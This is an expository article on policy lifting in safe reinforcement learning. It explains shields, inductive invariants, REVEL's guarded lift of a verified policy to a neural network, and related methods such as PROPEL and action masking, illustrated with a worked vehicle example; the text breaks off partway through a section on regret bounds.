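# Policy lifting in safe reinforcement learning: carrying a safe restricted policy over to a full agent

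## What policy lifting is and the concepts it needs

Policy lifting is a family of techniques in safe reinforcement learning that start from a policy proven safe in a restricted setting and build from it a policy for a less restricted one. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error: it acts, its environment returns a new state and a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's decision rule, called its policy, to increase the total reward. An agent that has to try actions to find out what they do will try some harmful ones, which is a problem for a machine that can crash. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note that penalizing unsafe actions does not guarantee safety, even after exploration has stopped.

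A guarantee needs a proof, and it is easier to prove things about simple policies. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, tried the best verifiers then available on the neural networks from their own control problems, and the verifiers could not verify any of the networks within half an hour. Six years later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Controllers are also harder to verify than the cases such competitions usually include. In an open-loop problem, the verifier checks the network's outputs once for a set of inputs. In a closed-loop problem, the network controls a system, so each output changes the next input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural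 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the example of a car that has to keep a safe distance over a period of time.

Engineers can easily certify a simple policy such as a linear quadratic regulator, which computes its action as a fixed linear function of the state. But Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) observe in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that hand-designed controllers of this sort typically recover only a small part of the region in which the system could be kept safe. Lifting is an attempt to keep the proof of safety while allowing a less cautious policy.

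### Decision processes, policies and proofs

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends on the current state and action alone and on nothing earlier. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. (Anderson and colleagues write the same thing with costs, and look for the lowest.)

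A policy class is a set of policies that share a form. The restricted class in the work of Anderson and colleagues consists of piecewise linear policies, in which linear conditions divide the state space into regions and the action is a linear function of the state within each region. A verifier can check these policies efficiently. Training takes place in the full class, which contains neural networks. An alternative to lifting is to stay inside a restricted class permanently. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) takes this approach for a hovering quadcopter. Certification before training yields a finite library of feedback laws that all keep the vehicle inside the same safe set. The learner only chooses which law to apply at each moment, so every policy it could learn is safe, but it cannot use a better law from outside the library.

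Probabilities are of little use in a proof that has to hold on every run, so Anderson and colleagues give the MDP a set of unsafe states and a second description of its dynamics, the worst-case model P#. For a state s and an action a, P#(s, a) is a set that must contain every state with a positive probability of coming next. It may contain other states too, though too many make the proof harder to find. If it omits a possible next state, the proof no longer guarantees safety. Anderson and colleagues built the models for their experiments by hand from the physics, replacing trigonometric functions with linear upper and lower bounds. Könighofer and colleagues treat the worst case as a game in which an adversary picks the next state from those the model allows. They state explicitly that the resulting guarantee is relative to the model, so it does not cover anything relevant to safety that the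 model omits.

Authors use the word "shield" for different things. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), it is the component that blocks or overrules unsafe actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a function from each state to the set of actions allowed there. Anderson and colleagues use it for the fallback policy. From here on, "shield" is used in their sense, to mean a policy with a safety proof that acts whenever the learner's proposed action cannot be shown to be safe. The monitor is the test that decides, before each action, whether the shield must act.

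What makes up the shield's safety proof is an inductive invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every initial state.
2. From any state in the set, the shield's action leads only to states in the set, whichever member of P#(s, a) comes next.
3. It contains no unsafe state.

These conditions imply safety by induction. The run starts in the set, each step that starts in the set also ends in it, and no state in the set is unsafe. So the run never reaches an unsafe state, no matter how long it lasts.

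The second condition matters most, because a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the safe set, which contains the states where no constraint is currently violated, from a policy's feasible set, which contains the states from which following that policy never violates one. A car travelling fast towards an obstacle may be in the safe set even though its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

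### A vehicle and a wall

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, kept small enough to check by hand. A vehicle is at distance d from a wall, and any d below 1 is unsafe. It starts with d somewhere between 3 and 5. At each step the next distance is

d′ = d − a + w,

where the action a, the distance driven towards the wall, lies between −1 and 2 (a negative action is reversing) and the disturbance w lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The worst-case model P#(d, a) is then the interval from d − a − 0.2 to d − a + 0.2. The shield is

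a = 0.5(d − 1.4),

so the vehicle covers half of its remaining distance to the point 1.4 at every step.

The claim is that the interval from 1 to 5 is an inductive invariant for this shield. It contains all starting distances and no distance below 1, which settles the first and third conditions. For the second, put the shield's action into the equation for the next distance:

d′ = 0.5d + 0.7 + w.

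The right-hand side grows with d, so checking the two ends of the interval is enough. From d = 1, the shield reverses by 0.2 and the next distance is at least 1.0. From d = 5, it drives forward by 1.8 and the next distance is at most 3.4. Every next distance therefore lies between 1.0 and 3.4, inside the interval. The shield's actions run from −0.2 to 1.8, within the permitted range, so the vehicle can carry them out.

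The interval from 2 to 5 also contains the starting distances and avoids the unsafe ones, but it fails the check. From d = 2, the shield drives forward by 0.3 and the next distance may be as low as 1.5, which is outside the interval. The shield is just as safe, but this interval cannot be used to prove it.

A verifier can find the right one by applying the dynamics to whole intervals. Anderson and colleagues use abstract interpretation, a method that tracks a set which is guaranteed to include every reachable state but may also include some unreachable ones. Here the starting interval from 3 to 5 becomes 2.0 to 3.4 after one step, 1.5 to 2.6 after two and 1.25 to 2.2 after three. The lower end halves its distance to 1.0 at each step, so it never crosses 1.0.

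The proof covers only the shield. A policy that always drives forward by 2, for example, could start at d = 2.5, which is safe, and one step later be between 0.3 and 0.7, outside the invariant. But the shield is more cautious than it has to be. From d = 3 it drives forward by 0.8, although driving 1.8 would leave the vehicle between 1.0 and 1.4, still inside the invariant. A learner could use that extra room.

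### Two restrictions, one word

A proof of this kind can restrict either the class of policies or the model of the world. Researchers use the term "lifting" in both cases.

When the policy class is restricted, lifting enlarges the set of policies and leaves the model unchanged. The vehicle still obeys d′ = d − a + w, but a neural network now helps choose a. Anderson and colleagues use the word this way in REVEL, their training method, which lifts a shield into a larger class by adding a neural component to it. The invariant keeps its meaning, but the new policy must still be shown to stay inside it. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extracts a simple program from a trained network and proves the program safe, but warns that the proof does not automatically lift to the network, which may behave in ways the program does not capture.

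When the model is restricted, the policy comes from a simplified decision process and has to run on a more detailed one. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) lift policies from an abstract model to the original one in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*. They do this through MDP homomorphisms, which are maps between decision processes that preserve their structure. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) use the same kind of construction in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, but call it transfer. They train a quadrotor's policy on a model that leaves out how the aircraft tilts and turns, then run it on the full quadrotor with a low-level controller underneath.

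Here the invariant may not hold, because it was proved for a different system. In the vehicle example, suppose the wheels slip, so the distance driven can differ from the commanded a by up to 0.1. From d = 1 the next distance can then be 0.9, and the shield's proof fails even though the shield hasn't changed. More generally, Rabiei and colleagues note that a policy that stays safe for all time on the reduced model can still violate the constraint on the full one.

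Some model lifts are exact. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends each state with a record of the rewards so far and lifts an existing policy by letting it ignore the record. Under the lifted policy, the original states follow one another with the same probabilities as before, so any safety property that concerns only those states carries over unchanged. The lift in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) is more involved because the small model merges groups of states among which the agent can circulate forever. Lifting turns a decision to leave a group into a shortest path to the state where the exit lies.

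### Four kinds of safety requirement

So far, "safe" has meant that the vehicle never gets closer than 1. This is an invariance property, which means that the agent never enters an unsafe state, either over a stated horizon or forever. Inductive invariants prove properties of this kind.

A goal-reaching property requires the agent to enter a given set of states, eventually or within a stated time. For example, the vehicle must come within 2 of the wall in at most four steps. With the shield, it does so even in the worst case, where its distances from the wall are 5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.0. A policy that always reverses by 0.2 never brings the vehicle closer to the wall than where it started, so it satisfies the invariance property but never reaches the goal. Many tasks require both invariance and goal-reaching. Yun and colleagues train a policy for "safe arrival", which requires the system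 to enter a small certified region within a fixed time and avoid every unsafe state on the way.

A goal with a deadline can be treated as a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues count "reach the target within 30 minutes" as one, alongside "never collide". If the state includes a clock, then any state in which time has run out before the vehicle arrives can be labelled unsafe. This does not work for a goal without a deadline, because a vehicle that has not arrived yet could still arrive later.

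An expected-cost constraint limits an average. Each state and action carries a safety cost, and the expected total over a run must stay below a threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations, in part because the total has the same mathematical form as the reward and standard training methods can handle both together. Individual runs may exceed the threshold as long as others make up for them. A chance constraint limits a probability instead. For the vehicle, with a horizon of T steps and a tolerated risk δ, it reads

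Pr(d ≥ 1 at every step from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose the safety cost is 1 for each step spent below distance 1. Over 100 typical runs, one policy spends ten steps in the unsafe zone during a single run, while another spends one step there in each of ten runs. Both average a cost of 0.1 per run, so an expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between them, but the probability of a violation is 0.01 for the first policy and 0.10 for the second.

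There is a bridge between the two constraints, and it runs in one direction. Every run with a violation adds at least 1 to the count of unsafe steps, so the probability of any violation is at most the expected count:

Pr(some step is unsafe) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

Wachi and colleagues give this inequality as a standard way to replace a chance constraint, which is hard to optimise directly, with a stricter constraint on the average. Rabiei and colleagues train this way, holding the expected count below δ. A policy can meet the chance constraint without meeting the stricter one. For example, with δ = 0.05, the policy with one bad run in a hundred easily meets the chance constraint but breaks the limit on the expected count. Discounting also weakens the guarantee, because it gives later violations less weight. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that,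 for its own choice of cost function, the risk can exceed the target by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), which vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Chance constraints usually have a finite horizon because small risks accumulate over time. If w were Gaussian noise, with no upper limit on its size, the vehicle would have some small probability of hitting the unsafe zone at every step near the wall, and over an endless run it would almost certainly hit it. The invariant above can hold forever because the disturbance is bounded by 0.2.

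A risk limit also differs from an invariance property because a monitor may need to know more than the current state to enforce it. Under invariance, an action that leads back into the invariant is acceptable whatever the agent did before. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step process in which a risky action has a 0.1 chance of disaster each time and the total risk may not exceed 0.1. The agent can take the risky action only once, so whether to allow it now depends on whether the agent has already taken it or will want to take it later, which the current state does not show. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves more generally that, for probabilistic safety, no shield, in that paper's sense of a component that blocks actions, can both guarantee the risk limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

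## Adding a neural network behind a verified safe policy

The vehicle's shield is more cautious than its invariant requires. REVEL, the training method of Anderson and colleagues, gives the unused room to a neural network. It starts from a shield g with an inductive invariant φ, and its lift step turns the pair (g, φ) into a triple (g, φ, f). The new component f is the network, which takes a state and proposes an action. One rule turns the triple into a policy h:

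h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

The monitor is the condition in this rule. It computes every state the worst-case model allows after the proposed action, and accepts the action only if all of those states lie in φ. This is a guarded lift, because the network acts only when the monitor accepts its action, and the shield acts otherwise.

Formally, the lift step puts g in the third place, giving (g, φ, g), so the lifted policy starts out doing exactly what the shield does. But training needs a network with adjustable weights, and g is a piecewise linear program. REVEL therefore uses imitation learning to fit the network f to examples of g's actions. Later updates can move f away from g.

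Suppose the vehicle is at d = 2, where the shield would drive forward by 0.3, and the network proposes 0.7. The next distance would be between 1.1 and 1.5, which is inside the invariant of 1 to 5, so the vehicle drives 0.7. If the network proposes 0.9, the next distance would be between 0.9 and 1.3. Part of that range is below 1, so the monitor rejects the action and the vehicle drives the shield's 0.3, which leaves it between 1.5 and 1.9. If the disturbance were uniform, driving 0.9 would keep the vehicle inside the invariant three times out of four, but the monitor still rejects it because the guarantee has to hold on every run.

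In this example, the monitor accepts an action a if d − a − 0.2 is at least 1 and d − a + 0.2 is at most 5. At d = 2, it allows any action from reversing by 1, the vehicle's limit, to driving forward by 0.8. Making these two comparisons for one action in one state is far easier than verifying the whole network.

### Why the lifted policy is safe

The claim is that every state the lifted policy can reach lies in φ, whatever f does. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The initial state is in φ by the first condition on an inductive invariant. Now suppose that the current state s is in φ. There are two cases:

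- The monitor accepts f(s). Then P#(s, f(s)) lies inside φ. The real next state is a member of P#(s, f(s)), so it is in φ.
- The monitor rejects f(s). Then the agent executes g(s). By the second condition on an inductive invariant, every member of P#(s, g(s)) is in φ, and the real next state is one of them.

Either way the next state is in φ, and φ contains no unsafe state. The induction therefore covers runs of any length.

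The proof assumes nothing about f. The network may be untrained, badly trained or chosen by an adversary, and its weights may change between steps. Each weight update produces a new f, but the proof still applies, so the guarantee can cover training as well as the finished agent. The proof does require the monitor to check the action that the agent actually executes. If a training algorithm added random exploration noise to the action after the check, the first case of the proof would fail.

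The proof does need a correct P#, a shield with a valid invariant, and accurate knowledge of the current state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety can only be decided if the system observes its state correctly within known noise bounds, so an autonomous machine's perception needs verification too. If the vehicle measured its distance as 2.2 when it was 2, the monitor would accept a = 0.9, and the vehicle could end up at a distance of 0.9.

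### The reviewer's objection

NeurIPS accepted the REVEL paper in 2020 and published its reviews. One reviewer wrote that all the safety guarantees seemed to come from the initial shield, but that imitation learning doesn't guarantee the network will exactly reproduce the shield's behaviour. The reviewer argued that moving to a neural network might therefore introduce unsafe actions even if the shield is safe.

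The reviewer is right that the network alone could be unsafe, but the monitor checks each action it proposes before the lifted policy executes it. At d = 1, the shield reverses by 0.2, the least that keeps the vehicle out of the unsafe zone in the worst case. A network that imitates the shield almost perfectly might propose reversing by 0.19, which could leave the vehicle at 0.99. The monitor rejects this action because 0.99 is outside the invariant, and the shield reverses by 0.2 instead. A poor imitation reduces the agent's performance through worse proposals or more rejections, but it can't make the agent unsafe, because the proof uses an action from f only after the monitor has checked it.

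After the rebuttal and a discussion with the other reviewers, the reviewer wrote that the safety concerns were "fully resolved". In the meta-review of Anderson and colleagues' paper, the main remaining concern was the time it takes to update the policy.

The same reviewer also asked how often the agent executes the network's action rather than the shield's, which the safety proof doesn't establish. If the monitor rejected every proposal, the lifted policy would be safe but would act exactly as the original shield does. Another reviewer noted that the method needs a manually constructed shield before learning can start. The lift extends an existing safety proof, so it doesn't help an engineer who can't find a first safe policy.

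### Adding the network's output to the policy

A year before REVEL, two of its authors had worked on a method that combines a program and a network more simply. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call it PROPEL. It starts from a policy π written as a short program. One such program controls the accelerator in a car-racing simulator by choosing between two standard feedback controllers, depending on how close the car is to the middle of the track. The lift adds a network to the program:

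h(s) = π(s) + f(s).

In this additive lift, the learning algorithm holds π fixed and adjusts f to reduce the expected cost. A later step looks for a new program that imitates the sum of π and f. Verma and colleagues call this procedure "lift-and-project", and REVEL has the same overall structure.

PROPEL has no monitor. Its decision process has a cost function but no set of unsafe states, and its theorems bound the expected cost of the learned programs relative to the best program available, without limiting where the agent can go during training. This is consistent with PROPEL's purpose, which is to find good programs that people can read and may be able to verify afterwards. But if an engineer starts with a verified π, the proof no longer applies once f is added.

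Suppose the program is the vehicle's shield, which outputs 0.3 at d = 2, and the network outputs 0.6. The sum is 0.9, the same action that REVEL's monitor rejected. Nothing blocks it here, so the vehicle may end up at d = 0.9. The practical version of PROPEL scales the network's output by a factor λ, so that h = π + λf. With λ = 0.5, the vehicle would drive only 0.6 and end up between d = 1.2 and d = 1.6. But λ is meant to steady learning, and a network output of 1.2 would bring the total back to 0.9.

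An additive lift can be safe only if the shield leaves a margin for the network's contribution. The original shield leaves none at d = 1, where an extra 0.1 of forward drive can take the vehicle to 0.9. A more cautious shield, a = 0.5(d − 2.4), moves the target point one unit further from the wall. Suppose the network can add between 0 and 0.5 to the shield's action. From d = 1 the combined policy reverses by at least 0.2, so the next distance is at least 1.0. From d = 5 the next distance is at most 3.9. The interval from 1 to 5 is therefore an inductive invariant for the combined policy, whatever the network adds within its limit.

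This proof treats the network as another bounded disturbance, which makes the combined policy cautious in every state. From d = 3, the cautious shield drives 0.3 and the network can add at most 0.5, so the combination can never drive more than 0.8. A guarded lift with the same invariant allows up to 1.8 from there, because its monitor computes how much room there is in each state, while the fixed limit of 0.5 has to be safe in the worst state.

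### Earlier shields

The idea of letting an untrusted controller act under supervision is older than REVEL. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought it to reinforcement learning with a method that computes all permitted behaviour before learning starts. Its "shield" serves as both the monitor and the fallback policy. The method takes a coarse finite model of the environment and a safety requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. It uses them to build a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the agent chooses its actions. Solving the game gives the winning region W, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

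The running example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds. The outflow may be zero, so opening the valve can raise the level by 6 litres before it can be closed. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The game for this small problem has 602 states, partly because it must track how long the valve has been in its current position.

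One version of the method checks the agent's action after it is chosen. If the action keeps the game in W, the shield passes it to the environment unchanged; otherwise the shield substitutes one that does. REVEL's rule is almost exactly the same, with φ in place of W. The main difference is how much the two sets allow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, allowing that action would create a real chance of a later violation in some environment consistent with the finite model, no matter what the agent did afterwards.

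REVEL's monitor does not have this property, because φ is an invariant for one particular shield, and a shield may have several invariants. For the cautious shield above, acting alone, the intervals from 2 to 5 and from 1 to 5 are both inductive invariants, and either one proves the shield safe. But a smaller invariant leaves the network fewer actions to choose from. At d = 3, a monitor that uses the first interval rejects any forward drive above 0.8, while a monitor that uses the second accepts up to 1.8.

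REVEL handles continuous states and actions directly. Krasowski and colleagues say that Alshiekh and colleagues' method suits only small discrete state spaces, because the computation needed to construct the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states.

Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* takes a different approach to continuous states. They use a theorem prover to verify a nondeterministic controller, which permits several actions in a state without specifying which to take. The proof covers every permitted action, so a learner can pick whichever earns the most reward. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, extracts a monitor from the proof and removes all the actions that fail it before the learner chooses. They contrast this with Simplex, an earlier design for running an untrusted controller inside a safety envelope, because they say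 Justified Speculative Control carries over the verification result as well as the existing controller. A second monitor checks whether the last transition fitted the model, since the proof relies on the model being accurate.

A train that must stop before a fixed point on the track shows what such a monitor looks like. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use this example, with a controller that may always brake but may accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards. If x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate, T the longest time until the next decision and e the stopping point, the condition for accelerating is

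x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

The second and third terms give the distance covered while accelerating, and the fourth gives the braking distance from the new speed. For example, a hypothetical train moving at 10 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T equal to 1 second, needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes now. If it accelerates first, it covers 10.5 metres and then needs 60.5 more to stop, 71 in total. With 60 metres left, the monitor allows braking and blocks acceleration, although the train can still stop in time.

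Alshiekh and colleagues fix the set of safe behaviours before learning begins, as do Fulton and Platzer. The learner finds better behaviour within that set, but the set doesn't grow. REVEL replaces g and φ during training so that the set can grow. Feng and colleagues instead prove safety once for a family of models, and their shield becomes more permissive as runtime measurements narrow down which model is right.

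### Replacing, masking or correcting an action

REVEL replaces any action not proven safe with the shield's action. Krasowski and colleagues sort 47 published methods by how they change actions, and find two alternatives. Masking, which Fulton and Platzer use, removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses. Correction moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Krasowski and colleagues call this action projection, but it is unrelated to the projection of policies in REVEL. At d = 2, the monitor accepts anything from −1 to 0.8, so replacement changes a proposed 0.9 to 0.3, while correction changes it to 0.8. Masking would have prevented the learner from choosing 0.9.

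Of the three methods, correcting stays closest to the learner's choice, but it tends to leave the agent with a small set of safe actions. After driving 0.8, the vehicle may be at 1.0, where it can only stay safe by reversing at least 0.2. If it drives the shield's 0.3 instead, it is at 1.5 or more and can still move forward somewhat. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, an agent that proposed a few unsafe actions in a row quickly ended up with a very small set of safe ones. Small numerical errors could also make the search for the nearest safe action fail, and the agent then needed a fallback controller anyway.

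The safety layer of Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, is a well-known example of correction. It concerns a safety signal c, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit C. A network trained on logged data supplies a vector k(s) that says how strongly each part of the action affects the signal, so the predicted next value is c(s) + k(s)·a. If at most one constraint matters at a time, the nearest action that satisfies the prediction has a simple formula:

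a* = a − λk(s), with λ = max(0, (c(s) + k(s)·a − C) / (k(s)·k(s))).

For the vehicle, let c = −d and C = −1, so that staying below the limit keeps it at least 1 from the wall. If the network has correctly learned that k = 1, then at d = 2 the proposal a = 0.9 gives a predicted distance of 1.1. That satisfies the constraint, so λ is 0 and the layer leaves the action unchanged, although the disturbance could still reduce the distance to 0.9. Setting C to −1.2 adds a margin for the disturbance, and the layer then reduces the action from 0.9 to 0.8. Dalal and colleagues left a similar small margin in their simulations, to allow for inertia, and report no constraint violations during training. Their guarantee is still weaker than REVEL's because it relies on a learned one-step prediction and has no invariant ensuring that a safe action will exist at the next step.

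Masking is simplest when there are only a few actions. Suppose the vehicle could only choose between −1, 0.5 and 2, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At d = 2 the mask removes the last action and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. Continuous actions cannot be removed one by one. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the learner's whole range of actions to fit the safe range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. The vehicle's full range, from −1 to 2, is centred on 0.5. At d = 2 the widest safe range with that centre runs from 0.2 to 0.8, which rules out reversing. Closer than d = 1.7 there is no such range. Replacement avoids this problem because it needs only one safe action in each state, and REVEL's shield always supplies one.

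When the network's action is replaced or corrected, the resulting state and reward belong to an action that the network did not choose. For example, the network might propose 0.9 while the vehicle executes 0.3. The training data can pair the state and reward with either the proposed action or the executed one, and can add a penalty for triggering the override. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss both penalizing the rejected action and giving it the reward that the substitute earned. They also suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. An agent that ranked 0.9 first and 0.7 second would then get 0.7, if that is safe, instead of an unrelated fallback.

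Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All the protected agents stayed safe throughout training, while the unprotected ones still committed violations after they had converged. On the quadrotor, the harder of the two tasks, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Penalizing the agent for triggering the override improved both replacement and correction. Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one helped correction but hurt replacement, possibly because the replacement action is often one the current policy would rarely choose.

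These results favour REVEL's choice only indirectly, because the main comparison replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, whereas REVEL replaces them with its current shield's action. Krasowski and colleagues did find that a fallback controller combined with a penalty was among the best methods they tried. But they tested only two stabilization tasks, and they caution that it is unclear how much the choice of replacement action matters on harder ones.

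## Training the lifted policy and projecting it back

In REVEL, Anderson and colleagues improve a policy by repeating three steps. They lift a shield into a guarded policy, train the network inside that policy, and search for a new shield that imitates the result, which becomes the shield they lift in the next round. They call the training the update step and the search the projection. Lifting alone does not improve the policy, because the network starts out as a copy of the shield.

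The update step is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent runs the guarded policy h = (g, φ, f), and a policy gradient algorithm estimates how small changes to the network f would alter the expected discounted cost J. It then shifts the network in the direction that lowers the cost, so the new policy is

(g, φ, f − η∇_F J(h)).

Here η is the learning rate and ∇_F J(h) is the gradient with respect to the network alone. The update leaves g and φ unchanged, so the safety proof still holds and REVEL can make many updates without running the verifier.

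REVEL approximates the gradient by differentiating the network and ignoring the guarded policy's switches between network and shield, where the cost may have no gradient. This makes some experience useless for training. Suppose the vehicle gets more reward near the wall, and at d = 2 the network proposes 0.9. The monitor rejects this, and the vehicle uses the shield's action, 0.3. If the network proposed 0.85 instead, the vehicle would still use 0.3, so the gradient is zero. Training gets no signal that a proposal of 0.8 would pass the monitor and do better. Such rejections are rare just after a lift, when the network nearly copies the shield, because the monitor accepts the shield's own actions. They become more common as exploration and training move the network away from the shield.

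### Finding a new shield

Training can only improve the policy within the current invariant. To enlarge the invariant, REVEL needs a new safety proof, and the verifier can only produce one for a simple policy. The projection step therefore searches for a provably safe piecewise linear policy whose actions are as close as possible to those of the trained policy.

In the vehicle example, the monitor with the invariant from 1 to 5 accepts a forward drive of up to d − 1.2, and the vehicle cannot drive more than 2. A network that has learned to approach the wall quickly would drive whichever of these is smaller. No single linear rule does that, because the action has to be constant above d = 3.2 and fall with the distance below it. But if the state space is cut at 3.2, two linear rules are enough:

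a = 2 for d above 3.2, and a = d − 1.2 otherwise.

This policy is also a valid shield. Above the cut, the next distance lies between 1.0 and 3.2, and below the cut it lies between 1.0 and 1.4. Without disturbance, the vehicle goes from 5 to 1.2 in two steps, while the original shield would have brought it only to 2.3.

REVEL finds such cuts by trial. It uses a heuristic to pick one region of the current shield, then samples a cutting plane, a linear condition that splits the region in two. It fits a new linear policy to each half and keeps the resulting shield if it imitates the trained policy better than the best one so far. Then it tries another cut. In the published pseudocode, every attempt splits the shield that entered the projection, so one projection adds at most one region.

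Each linear policy has to be safe as well as a good imitation. Anderson and colleagues fit it by repeating three operations:

1. Draw a box around the current parameters, with an interval for each number that defines the linear policy. Search the box for unsafe policies and trim it to remove them, until abstract interpretation proves that every policy in the box is safe.
2. Take a gradient step that makes the policy imitate the network more closely.
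3. If the step has left the box, move the parameters back to the nearest point inside it.

For example, suppose the cautious shield is a = 0.5(d − m) with m = 2.4, and the network drives faster, so each gradient step towards imitating it lowers m by 0.4. The first box covers m from 2.0 to 2.8. For any m in this box and any distance from 1 to 5, the next distance, 0.5d + 0.5m + w, lies between 1.3 and 4.1, so one interval calculation proves every policy in the box safe. The first gradient step takes m to 2.0, and the next box, from 1.6 to 2.4, also passes. The second step takes m to 1.6, where the box would run from 1.2 to 2.0. With m = 1.2, however, the distance could fall from 1.0 to 0.9, so the box is trimmed to start at 1.4. The next gradient step aims for 1.2, and the third operation moves m back to 1.4, which gives the original shield.

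The box moves with the policy because verifying the full set of safe policies in advance is generally intractable. Moving it means the verifier only has to check the policies close to the path that the fitting takes. As long as the box is at least as large as the gradient step, the safety requirement does not restrict that step.

Finally, REVEL computes an invariant for the new shield by combining the invariants of its pieces. The search minimizes the difference in actions and does not account for the invariant's size, so the new invariant is not guaranteed to contain the old one. It may be larger in one part of the state space and smaller in another.

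### When the new shield can take over

The proof for a new pair of shield and invariant assumes a starting state inside the new invariant. This condition always holds at the beginning of an episode, because every inductive invariant contains all the initial states, but it may not hold in the middle of one.

Suppose the vehicle is at 1.3, which is safe under the old shield's invariant, from 1 to 5. The new shield's invariant runs from 2 to 5, so the verifier never needed to check what the new shield does below 2, where its rule happens to be to drive forward by 0.5. If the new shield takes over now and has to act, the vehicle could end up at 0.6, outside both invariants. This can happen even though both shields have valid proofs, because neither proof covers switching from one shield to the other.

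The agent can avoid this by keeping the old pair until the current state lies in the new invariant. The old proof holds in the meantime, but the wait could be endless because invariance does not ensure that the vehicle ever reaches a distance of 2. REVEL's published algorithm does not include this check. It trains in episodes of at most 100 or 200 steps, so replacing the shield between episodes is enough, but a machine that runs continuously would need the check.

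Feng and colleagues prevent the problem by requiring that tighter bounds on unknown quantities, such as how strongly a train's brakes respond, can only make their invariant more permissive. If the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 metres per second squared, a train at 10 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, it needs 62.5 metres. Any state that was safe with the old bound is still safe with the new one, so the more permissive shield can take over in the middle of a run.

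### Mirror descent over policies

REVEL takes its loop from PROPEL, where Verma and colleagues faced a different problem. A program made of conditions and library calls may have no gradient with respect to its parameters, so they take the gradient step in a larger class that contains networks, then project the result back to a program.

This is a form of mirror descent, an optimization method for problems with a constraint. Starting from a program π, the simplest version performs two steps:

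h = π − η∇J(π), and then the new π is the program closest to h.

The gradient step is computed without the constraint and can violate it, so the projection maps the result back to a point that satisfies it. General mirror descent allows other measures of closeness, called Bregman divergences, each derived from a strongly convex function R. When R is half the squared length, the divergence is half the squared distance, which gives the version above.

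PROPEL does the projection with DAgger, an imitation learning procedure. The combined policy h drives first, and DAgger fits a program to its actions. Then the program drives, and DAgger records what h would have done in the states the program reached. It adds these examples to the data and fits the program again. Without them, the program would have no guidance in the states its own mistakes lead to.

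REVEL keeps this structure but replaces PROPEL's sum of program and network with the guarded rule, and allows only verified policies in the projection. PROPEL's results show why the proof has to be part of the training loop. Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five tracks in a car-racing simulator with 25 random seeds, starting from a slow hand-written controller that never crashed. On one track, the median lap time fell from 313 to 94 seconds, but the learned program crashed in 4% of seeds. On the longest track, it fell from 403 to 257 seconds, with crashes in 16% of seeds. A pure network trained with the standard algorithm DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) crashed much more often, in 24% and 92% of seeds on the same two tracks.

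### The regret bounds

Both papers ask how well the loop performs if it runs for many iterations. For REVEL, Anderson and colleagues state the bound

E[(1/T) Σ J(g_i)] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_J ζ).

The left side is the regret: how much more the shields cost on average than the best policy in the restricted class. The symbols mean the following:

- T is the number of iterations, and the sum runs over all of them.
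- J(g_i) is the expected discounted cost of the shield from iteration i, and J(g*) is that of the best policy in the restricted class.
- σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient estimates, so σ measures their noise.
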